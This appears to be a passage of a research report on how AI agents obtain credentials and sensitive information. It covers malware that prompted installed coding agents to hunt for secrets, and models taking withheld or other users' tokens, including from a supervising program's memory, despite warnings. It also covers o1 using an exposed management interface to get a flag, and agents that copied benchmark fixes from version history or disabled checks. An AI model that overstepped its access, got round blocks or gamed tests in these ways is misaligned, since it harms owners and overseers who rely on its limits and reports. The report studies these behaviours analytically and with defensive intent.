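In another test, security software blocked a download on a backup server. The agent looked through the scripts in its own tools folder, found an administrator password in one unrelated to downloads, and used it to get past the block. In a third test, agents writing social-media posts sometimes got a password past a filter on outgoing text.

Irregular reports no success rates, and its findings are easy to overstate. The agent on the backup server was likely to stop when the security software intervened, and the download succeeded in only one case. In the social-media test, the agents refused in most runs. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reported that the agents had published passwords without being asked, but according to Irregular, a malicious user had specifically requested the login details.

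The instructions were also unusually forceful. Irregular considers them typical of how developers encourage agents to persist, and milder versions probably are common. But the lead agent in the document test was told to be "ruthless", and in some runs it explicitly told the other agent to exploit vulnerabilities. No person asked for a break-in, but the agent that carried it out was following another agent's orders. The tests show that a refusal can lead to a search for credentials, but they weren't designed to measure how often this would happen under ordinary instructions.

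### Malware that used installed agents to search

Attackers can also use an agent's ability to search. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a programmer installed one, the malware collected credentials itself and then checked the computer for an AI coding agent. If it found one, it prompted the agent to list files that might be valuable. Docker explains that programs that steal credentials usually search a fixed list of places. This malware could also use an agent that already had permission to read most of the programmer's files.

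Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* treats this as a new version of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on a computer. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the wording of the request changed during the attack. The first version was mostly a conventional list of locations and name patterns, written as sentences. Later versions still gave examples, but they described broad kinds of file and left more of the choice to the agent.

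The fixed list that malware searches for and the owner's exclusion list each cover only the names that someone thought to include. If both lists contain the same well-known names, the exclusion list misses a forgotten copy under an odd name, but the copy is still fairly safe because the malware misses it too. An agent running an open-ended search could find it.

The search worked poorly. GitGuardian (2025) examined 366 machines on which the malware had targeted an AI tool and found that 95 (26%) had produced the list of files. Wiz estimates that the AI part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and the default limits on which folders Gemini could read stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

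Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in about 20,000 files taken through the agents. By GitGuardian's count, the first phase of the attack exposed 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked at the time. These included GitHub tokens, which the attackers used in a second phase to make private projects public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. The two companies used different samples, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the malware's ordinary collection routine clearly took most of the secrets. GitGuardian puts the share of victims with an AI tool installed at 33%, and Wiz puts it at roughly 50%. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* likewise concludes that the requests to the agents were not very effective and that results varied with the agent installed.

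These results apply to the agents of August 2025. A more capable agent would probably search better, but it might also recognise malicious requests better. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that Google's analysts later described a credential stealer called QuietVault, which also uses installed AI tools to look for further secrets. QuietVault closely resembles the Nx malware and is probably the same program, so it shouldn't count as a second case.

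### Evidence about command histories and caches

There is much less evidence about command histories and caches than about settings files and printed output. Of the 1,371 issues Chen and colleagues counted in careless skills, only five were in the category that covers histories and caches, which also includes temporary files and Git settings. In the one example they describe, a skill left a private key for signing software in a temporary file that other programs on the computer could read, so at most four of the five issues can have involved a history or a cache.

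That number is weak evidence about a computer in daily use. The researchers ran each skill in a new sandbox for at most two minutes per run, while a person's command history can build up over years. They were also looking for credentials that skills exposed, rather than recording what an agent finds on a well-used computer.

The incidents don't show whether agents find credentials in command histories or caches. Crane says only that the PocketOS token was in an unrelated file, and Irregular's agents found their credentials in source code and a script. Wiz sorts the secrets from the Nx attack by the service they belonged to, not by the kind of file that held them. There is also little evidence about saved logs, because most of the leaks that Chen and colleagues counted were in output that went straight to the model. The claim that agents will find credentials in histories and caches therefore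 rests mainly on how computers store data and on agents' ability to read those files. A direct test would be to plant fake credentials in the histories, caches and saved logs of a realistically cluttered computer, give agents ordinary tasks and count how many of the credentials they read.

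## Credentials held by running programs

An agent can reach a credential that isn't in any readable file, because running programs also hold credentials in memory. The shop owner can encrypt the publishing key on disk, but the publishing program has to decrypt it before connecting. Encrypting the key in memory wouldn't help much, because the program would still need ready access to the means of decrypting it.

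A running program typically holds credentials in its environment variables and its working memory. The working memory contains whatever the program has loaded or decrypted since it started, such as a temporary token from a login service. A chat app that stays open all day may hold a valid credential the whole time.

Common security advice favours environment variables because they keep secrets off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the owner's code runs in a sandbox. But if an agent that can run commands shares that environment, it can display the values. AI applications can also hold many credentials. The security consultancy SRLabs notes that they often have legitimate access to documents, calendars and identity systems, so one exposed environment can give access to systems well beyond the application.

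### Why other programs can see them

Operating systems let programs inspect one another so that, for example, a programmer can examine a frozen program or a monitoring tool can list what is running. The kernel decides who may do this largely by user identity, as it does for files, so a program can often inspect others that belong to the same user but not those that belong to the system or to another user. Many systems protect a program's working memory more closely than its environment variables, and administrators can further restrict access to both.

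Rules based on file names are poorly suited to protecting credentials held by running programs. The owner can list a settings file by name, but nobody names a region of memory. Linux presents information about running programs as a collection of files, but it labels each program's entries with a number assigned at startup and removes them when the program stops. A rule for the settings file matches none of these entries. The owner could exclude the whole collection, but many ordinary tools depend on it.

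Filters on variable names only affect the commands that the agent launches, so they don't remove the key from the environment of the publishing program if it is already running. Running the agent under a separate account, or in a sandbox that hides other programs, is a more direct fix because the owner doesn't have to know which programs hold a credential.

### Grith's audit of Claude Code and Codex

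In March 2026, Grith (2026), a company developing a security product for AI agents, measured how many running programs an agent's software could inspect. It asked both Claude Code and Codex to make a web service check the names, emails and passwords that people submit, which required about 20 lines of code in one file. Grith recorded every file that the agents and their helper programs opened.

Claude Code tried to open the environments of 752 processes (a process is one running instance of a program, and a large program can have dozens). It succeeded with 256, which were all the processes belonging to the current user. The kernel denied access to most of the others because they belonged to the system. In a second run, Claude Code succeeded with 254 of 756. Codex made no attempts.

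The 256 processes included 56 from the Firefox browser, 13 from Zoom and six from Slack, along with a database client and the service that stores the user's passwords. Opening the password service's environment shows how other programs contact the service but, as Grith points out, does not reveal the stored passwords.

The model almost certainly didn't choose these reads. Grith attributes them to a routine that Claude Code runs at startup, and the near-identical counts support this. If the model had chosen them, the counts would probably have varied more between runs. The model also had no reason to look in Zoom to check the format of an email address. Running the software without letting it contact a model would be a more direct test.

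Grith's explanation of the routine's purpose is less convincing. Grith says the scan was the only way for Claude Code to obtain the variables of the shell that launched it. But a program normally inherits a copy of those variables when it starts, so it shouldn't have to search for them. Claude Code also read the names and command lines of the running processes, so it may have been surveying those processes for some other purpose.

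Grith recorded when a program opened something but not what it read, so the trace does not show that any credential reached the model or left the computer. The audit is more useful as a measure of exposure, because a command the model chose to run would have run under the same user identity and could in principle have opened the same 256 environments. Deny rules probably wouldn't have stopped the startup scan, since the scaffold applies them to the model's tool calls and not to its own code.

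Codex can still collect credentials despite its zero. Before each command, it started a login shell, which loads the user's personal settings and any keys stored there. In Grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, Codex did this seven times in a session that only required it to reply "ok", while Claude Code never did. The zero also comes from one small task. Grith's *Wait - is this even Codex, or is it malware?* describes a Codex session about a network fault in which code inside Codex's own execution engine did nothing but read for four and a half minutes.

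Ordinary helper programs exposed credentials too. In both agents' sessions, the package manager opened its settings file, which contained a login token for a software registry, as it does whenever it starts. Claude Code also started the tester's connections to Gmail and Google Calendar, which the job didn't need. Grith doesn't describe any of this as malicious, and it published its scripts so that others can repeat the test. Both products have changed since March, so the counts may no longer apply.

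### The missing settings file

An agent can also expose credentials by reading its own environment. Udinmwen (2026) described a case that began with a routine code review in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, published on the technology site TechRadar in November 2026. An AI coding assistant could not find its settings file, so it reportedly read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

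Checking the environment variables is a sensible response to a missing settings file, since many programs accept settings from either place. But if the shop's agent displayed every variable to find the website's address, the scaffold would also return the publishing key to the model. Looking up the one variable by name would avoid this, but an agent that doesn't know the name has a reason to display them all.

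The original source of the story is hard to trace. TechRadar tagged it with NordLayer AI Scout, a product that brings a company's AI tools, prompts and agents into one view, according to *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The tag is weak evidence, but the story may have come from NordLayer, which would have a commercial interest in it.

The details are also uncertain. Udinmwen also describes an assistant that admitted leaking passwords and human-resources tokens after reading entire configuration files across 10 sessions. It is unclear whether this is the same incident. "Leaked" could mean that the passwords appeared in the agent's conversation or that they reached outsiders. An agent's admission is weak evidence of what happened, as it was in the PocketOS case. The failure is plausible, but the story can't support any estimate of how often agents do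 this.

### Withheld credentials and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published much better evidence about its own models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. Its own staff had been using early versions since 24 February.

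Early versions of the model sometimes searched low-level data about running programs for credentials. Several times they inspected the memory of a process and obtained credentials that Anthropic had intentionally withheld from the model. These were for messaging services, source control (the systems that store versions of code) and Anthropic's own programming interface. Occasionally the model made such attempts despite an explicit warning in the scaffold not to work around an obstacle.

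In one session, a user asked a model to fix a bug and publish the change with a digital signature. The model told the user it lacked the credentials to sign the change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched several kinds of places for credentials, and eventually tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the program supervising it.

The model's first response was the right one. The user's reply gave it some reason to think that signing was possible, but not that it was allowed to take tokens from another program's memory. Keeping a credential in a supervising program instead of the agent's own environment is sensible, but the session shows that this protects the credential only if the agent can't inspect the supervisor.

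Anthropic is "fairly confident" that in the incidents it observed, the model was at least loosely trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and was not pursuing a hidden goal. The signing session fits this reading because the agent began searching when its task was blocked. If Anthropic is right, owners could prevent some searches by giving an agent the access its task needs, or by making it easy for the agent to stop and ask. That would not help where the owner has good reason to withhold the access.

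Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. The count includes other reckless actions, such as shutting down colleagues' jobs, so fewer must have involved credentials. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the training in response and considers the final version greatly improved, but adds that the propensities "do not appear to be completely absent." Figures for how much staff used each version would make the improvement easier to judge.

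### Signs that the model recognised a violation

Anthropic also studied some of these sessions with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity as well as the text it produces. One method separates the activity into features, recurring patterns that researchers label by the kinds of text that activate them. Another uses a trained model to describe the activity in words.

During the signing session, a feature related to security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected another program's data, and it grew stronger during the memory search. The verbal descriptions mentioned extracting secrets and a risky long shot. Features associated with persisting after failure were also active, and Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

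Anthropic found that the model often represented an action as a violation while taking it, across the unwanted actions it analysed, even when the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show this. The evidence from the signing session is weaker, because neither method clearly showed that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, only that it had some awareness that they might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

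A feature can reflect the subject of an action without reflecting a judgment about it. A security engineer with full permission to examine a program's memory would also be thinking about leaks. In another session, Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. The model that produces the verbal descriptions can also invent details.

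Recognising a violation doesn't reliably stop the model either. In experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete, Anthropic artificially strengthened features related to violations. This sometimes made the destructive action more likely and sometimes made the model more cautious. Giving the model room to deliberate before acting generally reduced the risk. The experiments did not cover credential searches, so the results may not apply to them.

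### Credentials that belonged to somebody else

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had described simpler incidents. In one, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it instead of asking the user to log in. The model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

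In the second case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace messaging service, on the computer it was running on. It used the token to post a question from its user's account to an automated helper in a public channel.

The first case is harder to defend, because the model knew the token was someone else's. In the second, Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions, and the account belonged to its user. Still, permission to use a computer doesn't obviously include permission to post publicly under the user's name. Both tokens may have come from ordinary files rather than running programs. The PocketOS agent, which also ran on Opus 4.6, did something similar that April with a token from an unrelated file.

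It is hard to tell how common this was. Anthropic collected hundreds of observations from its staff and had another model review about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code during internal testing. The review found occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring tokens, but the card gives no rate.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on deliberately impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Each task included an obviously unwanted workaround, such as taking credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely to use these than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than previous models did, even when its instructions discouraged them. A model may more easily recognise that a workaround is off limits when a test makes this obvious than when it finds a stray token that would let it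 finish a real task.

Anthropic's tests of decision-making also provided little warning about Mythos Preview, since every version the company used seemed to pose less risk than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the newer model's greater danger in practice to its abilities and to the uses those abilities made possible, in which people gave it more access and checked on it less often. The company also had difficulty making its automated tests imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. When Anthropic first gave its staff the model, after a 24-hour safety review, it did not know how much risk the early versions posed.

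## Inferring sensitive facts that no file contains

An agent can retrieve a credential by reading a stored copy, but it can also infer a sensitive fact from items that are each harmless, as with the shop's unannounced second branch. An exclusion list can match a file's name or a key's format, but an inferred fact has neither until the agent writes it down, and even then a scanner would have no set pattern to search for.

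*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, distinguishes two forms of this problem. In the first, someone can deduce a fact they haven't seen from a single response. In the second, which the survey calls composition, they must combine two or more responses. Controls that check one step at a time do worst against composition, because each step looks acceptable. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) created composition scenarios by splitting sensitive attributes among several agents, so that no agent could reveal them alone.

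Agents also seem to protect this kind of information less well. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected credentials and explicit identifiers far better than contextual and behavioural information. The test kept only scenarios in which another agent had already leaked something, so its overall leakage rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, and its comparison between kinds of information is more useful.

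### Three harmless facts about a new product

Suppose the shop owner is secretly preparing to sell a new range of goods. The owner chose it from a wholesaler's public catalogue of 121 ranges, and no file on the computer names the range. While tidying the website's folder, the agent comes across a drawing of shelves for small jars, a reminder to keep the new stock out of sunlight, and a draft label in Portuguese.

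Say that a quarter of the ranges come in small jars, a sixth must stay out of sunlight and a twentieth need Portuguese labels. If these features are independent, each clue eliminates most of the 120 wrong ranges that are left:

| Clues the agent has read | Wrong ranges expected to fit |
|---|---|
| Small jars | 120 × 1/4 = 30 |
| Small jars and sunlight | 30 × 1/6 = 5 |
| Small jars, sunlight and Portuguese | 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 |

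With all three clues, the probability that no wrong range fits is (1 − 1/480)¹²⁰, or about 78%. In that case the agent has identified the project from a drawing, a reminder and a label that nobody would think to put on an exclusion list. Hiding the label would have left about five wrong ranges that also fit, but the owner would have had to know which clue to hide.

The agent could also be wrong. There is a 22% chance that at least one other range fits, and the chance is higher if most of the Portuguese goods come in jars. If the owner bought from a different wholesaler, even a perfect match in the catalogue would be wrong.

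An agent can reveal such a project without stating it. If the shop's agent searched the web for advice on jars, sunlight and Portuguese labelling, anyone who could see the searches could infer the project from the same clues. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests this by giving an adversary only an agent's web queries and having it try to infer private company information. The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for queries that helped the adversary.

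### The OpenClaw experiment

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Staff asked the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access, except for internal relays that connected the agent to language models.

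| What the agent concluded | Kind of clue |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware of the host computer | Hardware identifiers and system version details |
| The institute's name | Internet addresses in network settings and security certificates |
| A staff member's full name | A username in network settings |
| How the institute routed requests to language models | The agent's own settings files |
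| A timeline of the institute's research | The names of more than 1,000 models that the institute had adapted by further training |

Some of these conclusions are close to retrieval. The institute's name was in the settings, and the agent only had to notice it. The research timeline is a much better example of inference, because the agent worked it out from a pattern across a long list of names. AISI says this timeline of its own research is accurate.

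Staff strengthened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. The agent still learned the institute's name after staff hid the institute's addresses. Staff removed clues one at a time, but the agent could infer the same fact from several of them.

Removing everything may not work either. AISI points out that an empty environment can indicate a test, presumably because a computer in ordinary use is full of old files and unfinished work. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, which makes the results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

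Staff had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment measured its ability to do so rather than its tendency to do so unprompted. AISI also does not report how many of the agent's conclusions were false, so it is hard to judge how far someone who did not already know the answers could have relied on its account.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

An inferred fact can also lead an agent to protected data. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a test and that the test was BrowseComp, then retrieved the answers by decrypting the answer key.

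Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026 after improving its method for detecting unintended solutions. In the multi-agent version of the test, the new method flagged 11 of roughly 1,270 problems. (The total is estimated from Anthropic's correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell by 0.71 percentage points when the company discounted nine answers.) Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems. Opus 4.6 still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

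The 11 cases cover unintended solutions of any kind, including leaked answers that a model might come across while searching, so Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test in far fewer of them. Such behaviour was rare and hardly affected the score, but nobody had asked the model to identify the test, so the case is some evidence of propensity as well as capability.

### Personal attributes in ordinary text

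Researchers have measured inference about people much more thoroughly. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, age and income. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, linked the manoeuvre to Melbourne and correctly inferred that the commenter lived there.

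GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three was correct for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), although there were only 40 income labels. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

These figures measure agreement with human judgement, because the researchers labelled the profiles themselves and couldn't check the answers with the users. The labellers had search engines and could see which forum each comment came from, while the models had only the comments. A random guess would be right about half the time for sex but almost never for location, so the 86.2% for location is more impressive than the higher figure for sex.

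### From attributes to identities

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone. Netflix once published film ratings without customers' names, and researchers showed in 2008 that someone who knew a handful of a customer's ratings could find that customer's record. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents could do the same without a specially designed method. They altered some of the scores and dates in a small sample of one customer's ratings, then asked an agent to find that customer among 1,000 anonymous records.

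With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, almost the same as the older method. With only two, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. Ko and colleagues compare this with 56.0% for the older method, but that method reached 60.2% when they set it to tolerate the full range of date errors in the test, which seems a fairer baseline. Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, below both figures for the older method. The agents worked from plain instructions, so identifying people now takes less skill and labour, even where accuracy hasn't improved.

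Ko and colleagues also found that agents can identify people without being asked. Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 invented cases when the task was framed as ordinary analysis. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when explicitly asked. A privacy instruction reduced the linking but also made the agents worse at their task.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each user. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, at $1 to $4 per profile. In a larger test, the researchers used language models to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 forum accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the models found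 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the older Netflix method.

People who publicly link their accounts may not have tried to stay anonymous, so these rates are probably too high for people who try to. Redacted interviews that Anthropic published provide a more realistic test. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues named 11 of 33 scientists and judged nine of the names correct. The scientists in both samples had described their research, which is often published. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other jobs, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

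Nobody has a list of the right answers for those interviews, so Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial ones using public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They redacted the names and told agents to find the person behind each interview. The five best set-ups succeeded in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Three open-weight models still succeeded in 15% to 28% of cases without web search, using what they had learned in training, so blocking the web would not have protected those people.

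### How often the inferences are wrong

In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person 25 times, about one in ten of the names it gave, and declined to answer in most of the remaining cases. Agents that offer names more freely make far more mistakes. Wen and Li allowed several candidates per interview, and for six of the strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of the names were right. Of the names the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

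A model's stated confidence is a useful filter only after someone has tested it for that model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in a name as "High", it was right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "Very High".

The error rate also depends on how many of the people an agent tries to identify are in the database it searches. Suppose the agent correctly names 45% of those who are in the database and gives a wrong name to 0.5% of those who aren't. If it tries to identify 10,000 people and all of them are in the database, it names 4,500 correctly. If only 100 are, it names 45 correctly and about 50 people wrongly. A stricter threshold for accepting matches can offset this. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method could keep 90% of its matches correct even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, although it would then identify only about 9% of those who did.

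Wrong answers can harm people unconnected to the original text. In some of Wen and Li's cases, the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer. It named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of these cases.

Models also over-interpret what they know about their own users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models went beyond the evidence in drawing conclusions about invented users. The rate was higher for users who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than for users who defied one (37.0%), and this held for all 12 models. Models may therefore get some inferences right only because the user happens to fit a stereotype.

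### Whether guessing a password is inference

As a rule, nobody can deduce a key from other files, but passwords that people choose are an exception. If old notes show that the shop owner always makes passwords from the dog's name and a year, the agent could infer the likely password to the publishing account, even if it read only files it had permission to read.

Typing a guessed password into the login page is an attack unless the owner has allowed it, because the agent is trying to get past a barrier meant to stop anyone without the password. This is true even if the password is easy to guess. An agent that works through a list of common passwords is hardly inferring anything, since it could use the same list without knowing anything about the owner.

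A login page can limit attempts, record them and require a second proof of identity. These protections don't apply when an agent infers which product the shop will sell, because it doesn't have to get past anything and so leaves no failed attempt for the owner to notice.

### What removing names and metadata can do

Metadata is information attached to other data, such as who created a file and when. Much of what OpenClaw used was metadata. Removing it makes the easiest identifications harder but does little to prevent inferences from the remaining content. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removed places, ages, organisations and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points where the answer had been most obvious to human readers, but by only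 7.7 points where it had been hardest to work out.

Wen and Li compared several protections on 143 of their artificial interviews, using 12 set-ups. They chose interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, which is why the starting accuracy is so high:

| Protection | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
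| Masking passages that a trained model marked as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

In 85.3% of the interviews, at least one set-up still identified the person after the ordinary masking. False details worked much better, but they make the text less truthful, and some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. The instruction had the lowest mean, but its effect varied widely. Two set-ups stopped naming people correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick did so slightly more often than before. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it during its search.

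More selective editing requires knowing which details are revealing. Participants in *Beyond PII* (2025) tried to identify which personal attributes a language model could infer from a text. They found location easiest to spot and occupation hardest, and they often overestimated what models could infer. An owner with the same difficulty might remove harmless details and leave revealing ones.

A simpler option is for the shop owner to keep the plans for the new product where the agent can't read them. The agent doesn't need the shelf drawing or the draft label to change the opening hours. The reminder about sunlight would still fit about 20 of the 121 ranges in the catalogue.

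## Capture-the-flag and coding tests solved by routes their authors did not plan

Capture-the-flag tests can show more clearly than incidents how agents reach protected data, because the researcher knows where the flag is and which weakness should lead to it, and has a full record of what the agent did. But an agent that captures the flag gets the same score whether or not it took the planned route.

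When an agent reads a forgotten copy of the flag, the score overstates its skill at exploiting weaknesses. The agent has still shown that it can find a secret the designer overlooked. If the flag had been the shop's real publishing key, reading the copy would have exposed it just as exploiting the intended weakness would have.

Unplanned routes also make comparisons between models unfair. *Background*, published in late 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

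### The broken challenge in OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, describes an early case. OpenAI was testing o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which had not yet had its final safety training. One challenge required the model to exploit a weakness in software running in a separate container (a lightweight isolated environment). A bug in OpenAI's test system prevented that container from starting, so the planned solution was impossible.

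The model could not connect to the challenge, so it searched the test network for the reason. A misconfiguration had left open the interface that managed the test containers. The model used this interface to find the broken challenge and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the challenge with an instruction to print the flag.

OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting by a system administrator. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model responded to an impossible goal by gaining access to more resources. Both descriptions seem fair. OpenAI had asked the model to get the flag, and the test system stayed secure because its security did not depend on the boundary the model crossed. On a company's network, the same approach could have given an agent control of systems unrelated to its task.

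The model did this without being a strong hacker. Versions of o1-preview with about the same ability solved only around 7% of OpenAI's professional-level challenges, even with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reported that this kind of behaviour had not recurred in the finished model's cybersecurity tests.

According to a footnote in the September card, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, one challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one also worked. Few people would call this cheating, since the model still had to defeat the program it was given. Getting the flag from somewhere outside the challenge matters much more.

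### Flags without the planned exploit

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents retrieve a flag without visibly exploiting anything. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks and had two language models examine the records of all 1,435 attempts. Agents retrieved 62% to 87% of the flags through a verified exploit, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking considerably.

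Some of the remaining flags were obtained legitimately. Experts examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them. It had apparently memorized another nine in training. Some easy challenges may also require only noticing an exposed flag, so there would be no exploit to verify.

CAISI looked for clearer cases. It built a tool in which language models search the transcripts of its past tests for unplanned solutions (a transcript is the full record of an agent's messages, commands and results). People then checked each success that the tool reported. Hamin and Edelman give the results as lower bounds:

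| Test | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CTF challenges) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Caused the required effect, such as a crash, without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

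According to CAISI, the Cybench figure comes from only four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3 (both OpenAI models), and the 0.1% comes from only two, both by o3. Agents also found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, which is the closest of these cases to finding a forgotten credential. Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

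CAISI calls all of this cheating because of its effect on the measurement, whether or not the model broke a rule. CAISI had never told the models not to look up Cybench flags online. It has since added that rule, taken its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its cybersecurity tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

The UK institute AISI uses a stricter definition of cheating: an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in some of its CTF runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. This can't be compared directly with CAISI's figures, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, and the models were about a year apart.

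AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more. But a capable model's attempts can be more serious. OpenAI has reported that configuration mistakes gave some capture-the-flag runs in 2026 access to the public internet.

### Finished fixes in a project's version history

Coding benchmarks have the same weakness, with code as the hidden answer. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix and has to write its own, which an automatic grader tests. If the benchmark's makers copy the whole project and only reset it to the earlier version, Git may still hold the later versions, including the original fix. The shop owner made a similar mistake by deleting the settings file from the newest version but leaving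 it in an older one.

Users of SWE-bench Verified reported in 2025 that agents were finding later versions of the code they were asked to fix. CAISI checked its own transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later changes to a project, but never the fix for the bug it was working on.

A newer model did this much more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The agent extracted the fix from the version history in 9% of the runs and found it on the public web in 57%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the answer instead of working it out.

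SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from their copies of the projects, but Cursor was using older copies. Cursor then hid each project's history until grading and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do this far more, although OpenAI's models did not show the same increase.

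These figures also suggest that agents often look up answers they don't need. Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks with the routes open, and retrieved the answer in about 400 of them. With the routes closed, it solved about 103 fewer. Assuming the losses were all among those 400 tasks, it could apparently solve around three-quarters of them without looking up the answer.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs the same benchmark, reports a similar finding. A leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Neither comparison proves that the model worked out the remaining solutions by itself, because it may have seen the fixes during training.

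Dan and colleagues removed the later history from every task and cut off all network access except the connection to the model. They also had the grader apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project, because some agents that couldn't download a missing component had built a fake one elsewhere in the sandbox. With these protections, Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the tasks. The team had also repaired or discarded 480 of the original 731 tasks, so this score isn't comparable with older scores.

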